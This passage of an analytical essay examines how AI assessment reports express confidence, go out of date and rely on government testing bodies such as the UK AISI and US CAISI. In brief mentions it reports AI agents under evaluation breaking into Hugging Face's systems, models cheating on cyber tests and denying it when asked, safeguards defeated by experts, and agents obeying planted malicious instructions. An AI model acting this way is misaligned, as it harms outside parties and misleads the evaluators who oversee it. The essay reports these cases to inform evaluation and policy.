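Dethier points out a further difficulty, which is that the likelihood terms do not always refer to the same kind of probability. For the warming that people caused up to the 2010s, the panel combined three studies with these ranges:

- 0.89–1.17°C, from a Bayesian study, which starts from prior assumptions and updates them with data to give a probability that the true value lies in the range.
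- 0.92–1.30°C, from a study using classical statistics, in which 90% describes how often the method would capture the true value over many repetitions.
- 0.94–1.22°C, from a third study.

The panel took the smallest range that covered all three studies' ranges, to the nearest tenth of a degree, and called the result, 0.8–1.3°C, "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. Each study had given a 90% range, so the panel's claim was weaker than those in the studies. This is cautious and practical, but nobody can say exactly what has that probability. AI assessors would have a worse problem, because the margin of error on a test score, the median answer in a survey of forecasters and a line drawn through past results are even less alike than the three climate studies.

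### What readers take from the words

Calibrated words help only if readers understand them as intended, and most don't. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in which almost 11,000 people in 24 countries read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the panel had intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, while the panel uses it to mean at least 90%.

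Defining the terms elsewhere in the report does not solve this. One group in the survey could consult the panel's table of terms, while another saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better in every country and language, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of answers that matched the official meaning.

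Budescu also proposed changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. With cut-off points derived from American answers, about 40% of the British and Australian estimates fell in the right range, compared with 26% under the panel's definitions. Most estimates were still outside it, so adding the numbers is the better remedy, and it takes only a few characters.

Negative terms are even easier to misread. One of Budescu's co-authors reanalysed an earlier experiment in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World. In three of the four experimental groups, about a quarter of participants thought that "very unlikely" could mean a probability above 80%. Some of them may have read the scale backwards. An AI report that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" could therefore alarm some readers and reassure others.

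These participants were members of the public, and officials who read assessments for a living may do better. But the IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues also did poorly, even though they had the guidance.

### "Most experts agree"

The AI reports express certainty in ordinary words. Neither the introduction to the 2026 International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel's opening description of its own report defines a scale for those words.

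The 2026 edition summarises current capabilities in a table of five things that "most experts agree" AI can do, such as writing code for narrow tasks, and five that they agree it cannot do, such as carrying out projects of several days on its own. The table does not give the number of experts, their names or how their views were collected, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. Readers also can't tell whether the experts agree because good tests support the claim or because they share an impression. The climate panel rates evidence and agreement separately to avoid this confusion.

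When experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues usually describe each view without saying how many experts hold it. For example, they write that some experts expect current training techniques to plateau, while others expect progress to speed up as AI contributes to AI research. Similarly, some economists expect new jobs to offset job losses, while others expect employment to fall. These descriptions are fair to both sides, but readers can't tell whether a view is held by two people or by half the field.

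The edition uses "likely" for several kinds of claim. One is that AI adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" remains below 10%, an inference about something a survey could measure. Another is that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. Nobody could assign a probability to that prediction without first specifying how many tasks it covers and by what date. A rule that "likely" means at least 66% would force the writers to be more specific or to choose another word.

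A scale would also resolve an apparent contradiction. Bengio and colleagues write in their introduction that harms from AI-generated media now have "robust empirical evidence", but in their executive summary they describe systematic data on how common and severe these harms are as limited. Both statements can be true, because many documented cases show that criminals use AI for fraud, but not how often. In the climate panel's format, these would be two findings, one with robust evidence and one with limited evidence, and a minister would see at once which question needed more research.

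The 2026 edition does much better when it reports forecasts. It includes a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would answer 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems correctly by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Anyone can check such a forecast later. The UN panel's figure for 2026 is 88%, which suggests that these experts were too cautious, though it may cover a different set of problems.

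Another forecast concerned the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put it at 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, put it at 8%. In the climate panel's vocabulary, 20% would be "unlikely" and 8% "very unlikely". Readers given only those terms would know that the two groups differed but not by how much, so Bengio and colleagues were right to print the numbers.

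The UN panel states once, at the front of its report, that the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", none of whom has to endorse every point. With 40 members from 37 countries, a general statement like this was probably unavoidable. But it applies to the whole report, so readers can't tell which findings divided the panel, even though the United Nations describes documenting disagreements as part of the panel's mandate. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, at least had a section headed "Differing views". A rating beside each main finding would be more useful than either approach, because readers would see any disagreement next to the finding it concerns.

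### Rating METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in both reports is METR's estimate of how fast AI agents are progressing to longer software tasks. From agents' results on about 170 tasks, which take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours, METR fitted a curve for each model that relates success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

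1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's 50% time horizon. Plotted against the models' release dates, the horizons show how quickly the length doubles.

The length of task a system can handle depends heavily on the required success rate. According to Bengio and colleagues, the most capable systems succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. These figures imply that *b* is about 0.86. On the same curve, success would reach 90% on tasks of about ten minutes and 99% on tasks of about half a minute. The curve may fit badly this far from the 50% point, but an employer who needs near-perfect work should not plan around the two-hour figure.

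The 2026 edition gives a doubling time of about seven months, over a period of six years. The UN panel gives four to seven months and attributes the range to "one study". It looks like a margin of error, but it probably combines two periods, since METR's 2025 preprint estimated seven months for the years since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The gap soon becomes large. After *m* months with a doubling time of *d* months, the length has grown by a factor of

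2^(*m*/*d*).

A length of half an hour would grow to about five and a half hours in two years if it doubled every seven months, and to 32 hours, or four working days, if it doubled every four months. A government planning for the labour market would need to know which doubling time applies now.

Authors have to decide what kind of work the finding covers before they can rate it. The table shows confidence ratings for the same growth rate, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, across three kinds of work.

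| Kind of work | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Medium | High | High |
| Software work in general | Limited | Medium | Low |
| All office work | Limited | Low | None assigned |

The evidence for METR's own tasks is a direct measurement that covers six years and many models. It falls short of robust because one organisation chose the tasks, timed people doing them and analysed the results. Few people dispute that the doubling time averaged close to seven months over the whole period. High confidence seems right, though another team could reasonably choose medium.

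Software work in general is messier than METR's tasks, and code that passes automatic tests may still not be ready to use. When METR repeated part of its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, it found a doubling time of under three months. This supports the claim that agents are handling longer tasks, but not the particular rate. An assessor could therefore assign high confidence to the trend and low confidence to its rate.

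There is little evidence to rate for office work as a whole. No automatic test exists for tasks such as drafting a contract or negotiating with a supplier, and few researchers have timed people at such work to compare them with agents. Bengio and colleagues write that projections outside software are scarce and that experts disagree about whether recent gains will carry over to other fields. Under the climate panel's rules, Bengio and colleagues would report limited evidence and low agreement and assign no confidence level.

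All three rows use the same measurement. The rating falls because each wider claim requires evidence about more kinds of work, and METR's tasks provide no evidence about those additional kinds.

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill's approach would also let authors report a wider range with higher confidence. For METR's own tasks since 2024, they might have medium confidence in a doubling time of four to seven months and high confidence in one of three to twelve months. The wider range would be enough for an official who only wants to know whether a rule written this year will still fit next year's agents.

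Projections need their own rating. Both reports say what will follow if the trend continues, and the UN panel concludes that agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. If the trend continues, that conclusion is simple arithmetic and almost certain, but the evidence that it will continue is much weaker. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to rate a condition and its consequence separately because readers can easily mistake the certainty of the arithmetic for certainty about the forecast.

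### Problems with rating AI evidence this way

Ten papers that use one benchmark can look like robust evidence while sharing the same faults. If the errors in *n* results have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is worth only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. With ten papers and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2. The 2026 edition cites METR's preprint in all three sections of its first chapter, and the UN panel relies on one study for the same trend, but all these citations add up to one line of evidence. The climate panel's guidance already specifies independent lines, so this is mainly a danger for raters who count papers. A short list of the separate datasets behind each key finding would prevent it. METR's work on SWE-bench Verified might count as half a line, since the tasks were different but the analysts were the same.

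Agreement is harder to fix because it depends on who is asked. The forecasters who put rapid acceleration at 20% and those who put it at 8% were both well qualified, but a panel of one group would have reported a different consensus from a panel of the other. Even the climate panel's guidance contains little on how to judge agreement, and the IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues gave it less weight than evidence. An AI assessment could at least show how its own members' views differ. The 40 members of the UN panel could each rate a dozen findings privately before discussing them, and the report could publish the distribution of ratings. Reporting that 25 members chose "high" and 15 chose "low" would be more informative than reporting "broad consensus".

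Climate findings also have support from physical theory. Physicists understand why carbon dioxide warms the air, and the IPCC considers this kind of mechanistic understanding as evidence. Nobody has a comparable theory of why the length of software tasks that AI can complete should double at a steady rate. That is a good reason to give AI trends lower confidence ratings, especially when they are projected into the future. They should still be rated, because a reader who sees no rating may assume that the trend is as well understood as the greenhouse effect.

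A formal scale can exclude knowledge that doesn't fit it. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book on the IPCC, warns that small field studies and interpretive social science rarely qualify as "key findings" because authors find them hard to calibrate. In AI, the same could happen to interviews with workers or detailed accounts of people harmed by chatbots. Authors can avoid this by rating the evidence and agreement for such work without insisting on a confidence level.

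The chapter also describes how calibrated language became a bargaining tool. When governments approved a summary line by line in 2021, the Saudi delegation objected to calling a human influence "dominant", partly because that was not a calibrated term. This tactic is less of a risk for the AI reports as long as their writers keep full discretion over the text.

A confidence rating may remain in use after its evidence is out of date. "High confidence" sounds permanent, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that authors tend to stay too close to earlier estimates. Because a new model can change a benchmark result within weeks, every rating should include the date of its evidence and, where possible, a condition for reopening it. For METR's trend, the condition might be that two successive leading models have time horizons well off the trend line.

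All this takes time, and AI assessors have even less of it than climate authors. It would be a mistake to copy the two special reports of 2019, whose summaries contain about eleven calibrated terms per page. Assessors could manage to rate the dozen findings that a minister is most likely to act on. They could write the rest in ordinary prose and reserve "likely" for findings whose ratings support it.

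## What happens when results change faster than reports?

Even a dated rating describes evidence that is older than the report, because the report's writers had to stop reading before they published. The IPCC calls this deadline the literature cut-off. For the physical science volume of its sixth assessment, it considered only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021. Governments approved the volume that August, about six months later.

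A fixed cutoff date protects the review, because outside experts comment on a particular draft. If authors kept adding studies afterwards, the published text would contain claims that no reviewer had seen. Chapters have to agree with one another, which is difficult if one team uses newer estimates than another. The cutoff also makes it harder for authors to include a late paper just because they like the result or wrote it themselves.

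A six-month delay in reporting matters very little in climate science. People are warming the planet by roughly 0.2°C a decade, so half a year adds about 0.01°C, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. But METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, grows by about 80% in six months if it doubles every seven months.

AI assessors leave a shorter gap between the evidence cut-off and publication. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence "published before December 2025" and released their report on 3 February 2026, two months later. The United Nations panel gives no cut-off in the description of its report, which came out on 1 July. Its reference list includes a web page from May 2026, and its benchmark chart has two headings, one with data to April and the other with data to May. A single new model could change the top of the chart in that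 month, whereas a month's difference would be trivial in a climate report.

### The late note about o3

OpenAI announced o3's scores on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after writing had ended on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, left the chapters unchanged and added a note about the new scores, about a page long with a chart.

The note's text states that o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests, but it gives no scores. The table gives the scores announced in December for the four tests in the chart's key, and the results for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025.

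| Test | Announced in December 2024 | Tester | Released model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | about 25% | OpenAI | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI | 76% and 88% | ARC Prize | 41% to 61% | ARC Prize |
| AIME 2024 | 97% | OpenAI | 92% | OpenAI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | OpenAI | 69% | OpenAI |

OpenAI produced three of the four December results itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the ARC-AGI test, produced the fourth by running o3 on puzzles it does not publish. The 88% score on that test took 172 times as much computing as the 76% score.

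The ARC-AGI row suggests that the FrontierMath score fell because the system changed, rather than because a company had flattered its own product. The score fell on ARC-AGI too, although the same tester ran both tests. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, and every setting on sale used less computing. Governments that read the note in January were reading about a system that nobody could buy, then or in April. The note was early more than wrong, since in December 2025 ARC Prize measured about 90% for GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that customers could use, at a small fraction of the cost.

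Outside reviewers had read the chapters, but Bengio mentions no review of the note, which he wrote partly in the first person. He also discusses DeepSeek's R1, which came out on 20 January, nine days before the report, so there was hardly time for anyone to comment.

He was still careful to point out that no public information existed about o3's performance on open-ended tasks, and that nothing yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks. But he left out OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which a reviewer might have caught quickly. He also asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He named the affected areas, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs and loss of control, but didn't say how much any particular finding should change, so officials reading the full report had to work that out themselves.

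### The overtaken statement on mathematics

The 2026 edition has no such note, and one of its statements is now more outdated than anything in its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues' table of things that most experts agree AI cannot do includes solving mathematics and science problems "that require novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning".

On 8 September 2026, seven months after the report came out, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about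 the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic problems. By early December, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved within six months, according to djbinder's "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (LessWrong, December 2026).

One defense of the old statement is that these systems search on an enormous scale, or borrow ideas, without any insight of their own. The 3-SAT result is better evidence on this than Navier–Stokes, where the source of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found the core algorithm with no human input. If finding a new algorithm for a problem that specialists had studied for decades does not take novel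 insight, it is hard to see what would. Brute search helps most with finding counterexamples, but djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, these made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The science half of the statement has weakened too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model also formalised the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, but this meant putting an existing proof into a form that a computer can check rather than solving an open problem.

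The statement may not have been entirely true when the report went to press. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that the edition lists among its examples of AI agents, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than the method mathematicians had relied on since 1969. "Cannot" was already too strong, and a minister would have learned nearly as much from a sentence such as "by November 2025, AI had solved none of the most famous open problems in mathematics," which would still be true.

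Other entries in the same table have lasted better, such as the one on AI's weaker performance in languages with little digital text. In November 2026 the UN panel still found substantial gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN's network of innovation staff. Companies compete much harder over mathematics and programming than over languages such as Amharic. Report writers could use that difference to guess which of their "cannot" statements will become outdated first.

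### From 45% to 74% on Humanity's Last Exam

The United Nations panel reported in July that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions its makers had filtered to be hard for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. A reader who compares the two figures will conclude that the best score rose 29 percentage points in about half a year.

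The two results were obtained under different conditions. Anthropic's model had tools, which for a test like this typically means searching the web and running code. The UN panel took its figure from a leaderboard that Scale AI runs for the exam Phan and colleagues built. Each model on that leaderboard receives the public questions with a standard prompt asking for an answer and a level of confidence, and another model marks the answers. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists the exclusion of tools among the shortcomings of Scale AI's official leaderboard. Zoom has its own product to promote, but its description fits Scale AI's stated method.

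Tools help in more than one way. A model that can run code makes fewer slips in a long calculation, which is a real gain for people who use it at work. A model that can search may find a page that discusses the question. To guard against this, Phan and colleagues looked in early 2025 for questions that a model answered correctly with search and wrongly without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. But the remaining questions have now been public for a year and a half, so people have had time to write about them.

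Comparing scores on the same leaderboard is fairer. By late November 2026, the top score on Scale AI's list was 54.8%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The next five scores ranged from 44.3% to 46.5%, too close to rank. About 10 of the 29 points therefore reflect progress under the same conditions. The other 19 reflect a mix of the tools, Anthropic's own set-up and perhaps a stronger model than any on the list.

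The choice of comparison determines whether progress appears to slow down or speed up. Scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, or 2.3 points a month. Later results on the same leaderboard show a slowdown to about 1.5 points a month, while switching to Anthropic's figure gives nearly 5, which looks like a sharp acceleration. The slowdown is not certain, since the leaderboard may not have tested the newest models and errors in the answer key limit the best models' scores. Even so, updating the report only by replacing 45% with 74% would be worse than leaving it unchanged.

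In September 2026 the exam's makers released a new edition of HLE-Rolling, a version they have corrected over the past year. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. The new edition is probably a better test, but a model could score lower on it than on the original without being any weaker. If the next assessment switches versions, it will therefore have to start a new line on its chart.

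### How delay adds up

METR's measure grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) in *m* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. A figure read *m* months after the cut-off is therefore too low by that factor. The UN panel gives a range of four to seven months for *d*, which produces these results.

| Months after the cut-off | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
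| 8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 14 | 4 | 11.3 |

The first row is the day the 2026 edition came out. The last is early February 2027, when a third edition would be due if the series stays annual, so the evidence will be roughly 14 months old before a new edition replaces it. The 2026 edition reported that the best agents completed tasks of about 25 minutes with 80% success. If the slower rate has held, the figure in February 2027 should be an hour and 40 minutes, and at the faster rate nearly five hours. A labour ministry might reasonably ignore an agent that can usually complete 25 minutes of a programmer's work, but it should not ignore one that can complete a morning's work.

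Most of this delay comes after publication. If the writers had included evidence up to the day of release, the factor at the end of the year would fall from 4 to 3.3 at the slower rate and from 11.3 to 8 at the faster one. Shortening the gap between cut-off and release would therefore help less than one might expect, and it would give reviewers less time.

Reporting the rate of change along with the level works better and adds no review time. Suppose a report gives a level of 25 minutes as of November 2025 and a doubling time of seven months, but the true doubling time is four months. After 14 months, a reader who projects the figure forward at the reported rate will be too low by a factor of 2.8 (11.3/4), while a reader who has only the level will be too low by a factor of 11.3. The 2026 edition gives both numbers, but readers have to do the multiplication themselves.

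The same formula also shows how long a number stays usable. If readers can tolerate an error of a factor *k*, the figure lasts for

*d* × log₂ *k*

months. An error of 50% takes about four months to build up at the slower rate and 2.3 at the faster. In the second case, the 2026 edition's figure would have expired about a week after publication.

This kind of projection assumes that the trend will continue, which nobody can guarantee. It also works only for quantities without an upper limit. A score of 45% cannot double twice, and the outdated part of a report on such a score is usually the impression that the test is hard.

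### Short updates between editions

Bengio's team has tried publishing more often. It issued two "key updates" before the 2026 edition, one in October 2025 on capabilities and one in November on risk management. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and governments could read about it three months later in the October update instead of waiting more than six months for the full report. The November update reported, ten weeks before the full edition, that three leading developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

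Ten weeks is a modest gain, but it may be worth having for a warning about biological weapons. A short document on one subject is also easier to review than a report of more than 150 pages, because specialists can read all of it and don't have to wait for colleagues in other fields to finish their chapters. But an update reaches only people who know it exists, and someone who opened the January 2025 report in November still found the old text.

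The UN panel's mandate provides for thematic briefs in addition to the annual report. In July the panel listed possible subjects, including the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in space, the courts and financial markets. Two briefs had appeared by late November, neither on a listed subject. The list was never meant to be complete, which was sensible, because no one could have scheduled the first brief in advance. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

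*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for that brief, is dated 21 September. The panel concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people can reliably control such agents today. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. Bengio helped lead both groups, so this looks like a reversal within eight months.

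Part of the difference between the February and September documents is a change in how they define loss of control. In February, it meant that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September, it meant that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a lower bar. People did stop the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so it would not have counted under the February definition. The evidence had become more worrying, but an official comparing the two documents could easily overestimate how much. Each brief should list the earlier findings it revises and say whether the facts or the terms have changed.

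The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the press release mentions no outside review. It says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which protects the scientists from political editing but doesn't check the science. The press release also prints the same sentence twice in a panel member's statement, a small sign of haste.

The second brief, on how countries can build AI capacity, came out on 22 November, the day before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The first came out as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The July report also came out a few days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Ministers are more likely to read a document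 just before a meeting, but benchmark results change regardless of when meetings are held. Neither brief is mainly about test scores, so the July figures will probably not be updated until the 2027 report.

### Living reviews and expiry dates

In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 medical reviews and looked for later evidence that would change a conclusion or noticeably change the size of an effect. Half the reviews lasted at least five and a half years, but 23% needed updating within two years, and 7% were already out of date when published.

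Medical reviewers use living systematic reviews for the fastest-moving questions. They decide in advance how often they will search for new studies, often every month, and what kind of result will make them revise the text. Between revisions, they tell readers when they last searched and whether they found anything. Cochrane, which produces many of the best-known medical reviews, reserves this method for questions that meet three conditions, all of which apply to AI capabilities: the question matters to decisions, the evidence is still uncertain, and new studies are likely to appear.

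An annual AI report cannot replace a single finding the way the World Health Organization (WHO) could replace a single recommendation in its living guideline for COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020, the WHO advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after a new trial, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness who were at high risk of hospitalization. Doctors could see which recommendation had changed, for whom and because of which trial, while the rest of the guideline stayed in force.

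Frequent updating raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real difference. If two treatments are equally good, a single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of finding a difference by luck. Researchers who test five times as the data build up have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The problem is worse in benchmark charts because they show the best score so far, so a lucky result can raise the line and no later result can lower it. A living chart drawn in December 2024 would have added o3's scores within days. Unless its rules required rechecking them, it would have kept those scores the following April, when the released model did worse.

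Labour is the other obstacle. Medical reviewers following one drug may have a few new trials a month to read. Artificial Analysis (November 2026) noted in "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" that Google alone released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. A full assessment covers dozens of questions, and no volunteer panel could keep all the answers current at that pace.

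Climate scientists have found a way to update key figures without repeating a full assessment. Since 2023, a group led by Piers Forster has published *Indicators of Global Climate Change* each year, following the IPCC's methods as closely as it can. The first edition estimated that, from the start of 2023, people could emit another 250 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The IPCC's estimate, counted from the start of 2020, was 500 billion. Some figures become outdated quickly even in climate science, but the yearly update meant governments did not have to wait until the end of the decade for a new estimate.

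The arrangement suits benchmark scores because the difficult judgements come first. Reviewers can take months to settle which tests to follow, whether models may use tools, who runs the tests and how many times. A small staff can then add results every month under the agreed rules, checking each new figure without reopening the debate. Anthropic's 74.2% would have gone on a separate line for models with tools, or been left out. The arrangement wouldn't work for findings such as the one on loss of control, where the evidence is a single complicated incident and experts have to argue about what it means. For such findings, a brief checked by three outside reviewers and published a month later would be more useful than one timed for a summit.

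For everything else in the report, adding an expiry date is the remedy that takes the least work. The formula above gives the date for a trend. A statement that AI cannot do something needs a condition instead, such as "until an AI system solves a problem that specialists have worked on for ten years". Reviewers would approve the condition along with the statement. Once it was met, staff could mark the statement as expired in the online version the same week, without asking anyone to reassess all the evidence on mathematics.

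Some officials would treat an expired finding as false, though it may still be true. The gap between English and Amharic could easily outlast any expiry date an author picked. A longer term, perhaps three years, would suit that finding, and if it then expired, readers would at least know that nobody had tested the gap again.

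## What changes when governments run the tests themselves?

A small staff that adds scores to a chart under agreed rules could also run the tests, and several governments already employ people to do so. The assessment reports use a selection of scores published by others, whereas a state testing body picks the test, runs it on the models and reports its own results. It can produce results that no developer has published, and it has no product to sell. But readers then depend on one organisation to choose the test, run it and interpret the result. The climate panel avoids this by doing no research of its own.

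### The British trends report

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models in November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, drawing on tests of more than 30 models.

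| Subject | What AISI tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each | Models passed the biology experts' average in 2024 |
| Cyberattacks | Tasks at four levels of difficulty | Apprentice-level tasks: under 9% in late 2023, 50% in 2025 |
| Software | Tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023, over 40% by mid-2025 |
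| Self-replication | 11 of the 20 tests in AISI's RepliBench | Under 5% in early 2023, over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Safeguards | Experts trying to extract forbidden answers | They succeeded with every system |

These subjects are much closer to governments' concerns than the mathematics and science questions in the other reports' headline charts. Some of the results have no equivalent in a company announcement. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. In a separate study, people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus with a leading model and the internet as with the internet alone. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain.

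Other figures are easy to misread. AISI reports that models now exceed its PhD-level baseline by up to 60%. The experts averaged only 38% on the biology questions, so the best model's score is about

0.38 × 1.6 ≈ 0.61.

A reader who took the 60% as percentage points would think that the model scored 98%.

Outsiders can check little of this. AISI does not name the models or companies in its charts, most of which show only the best result so far. It withholds the methods for its most dangerous tasks, and for one simulated network attack with nine stages, it gives results for only the first three. AISI says it wants to illustrate trends rather than compare developers. Publishing methods for testing weapons knowledge would be a bad idea, but leaving out the names is harder to justify on safety grounds. If AISI named the models, readers could compare its scores with those in the developers' system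 cards and learn whether company scores tend to be too high.

The private questions do protect the results from contamination. Here secrecy makes a score more accurate and less verifiable at the same time.

AISI acknowledges that its tests have limits. Developers give it access through the same kind of interface that customers use, sometimes before release or with different safeguards, but often don't let it retrain the model. AISI also gives models less computing time than they could use. In one experiment, two weeks of work on a model's tools and instructions raised its score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. All this suggests that the published scores are too low. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later AISI test in which all five leading models cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. This suggests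 that scores are too high, because a solved task is weak evidence of hacking skill if the model found a way around it.

AISI promised regular editions of the trends report, and in 2026 it published shorter updates on single subjects, which do name models. One update reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time, so the result doesn't establish which is better. But because the update gives the models' names and scores, readers can make that calculation and ask either company about it.

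Another update shows that an aggregate can leave out differences between domains. The trends report used outside data on general ability and software tasks to put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. In AISI's own cyber tests, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the update as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. By mid-2026 that gap had narrowed to four to seven months. A government that wants to know how soon anyone can download a capable hacking model needs the cyber figure, and AISI had the data for it when it wrote the trends report.

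### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes nearly the opposite approach: it names models and ranks them. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

CAISI's first such evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model led on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's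 most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the same announcement that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The second statement is a policy recommendation, which no benchmark could establish.

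Critics objected to the framing and to the choice of tests and models. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, hidden access or stolen data in DeepSeek's models, and accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. Hansen's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) noted that the four American models did not include xAI's Grok, which had produced misinformation and hateful language. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that CAISI had to write its own test of Chinese propaganda because no standard one existed, and cautioned that other benchmarks might give different results.

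Some of these objections are stronger than others. GPT-5 and V3.1 both came out in August 2025, so CAISI did not compare a new American model with an old Chinese one. The results on planted instructions are also just as worrying for a business that wants to use an agent, even without hidden code. But the propaganda test is one-sided, because the published findings include no matching test of how readily models repeat the American government's positions. The cost finding was also selective. CAISI announced that "one U.S. reference model" did similar work for 35% less than the best DeepSeek model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini, a cheaper relative of the model that produced the best scores, so a customer could not have had both the best performance and the lower price.

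### Two months behind, or eight?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of tests matters. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading models.

| Domain | Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
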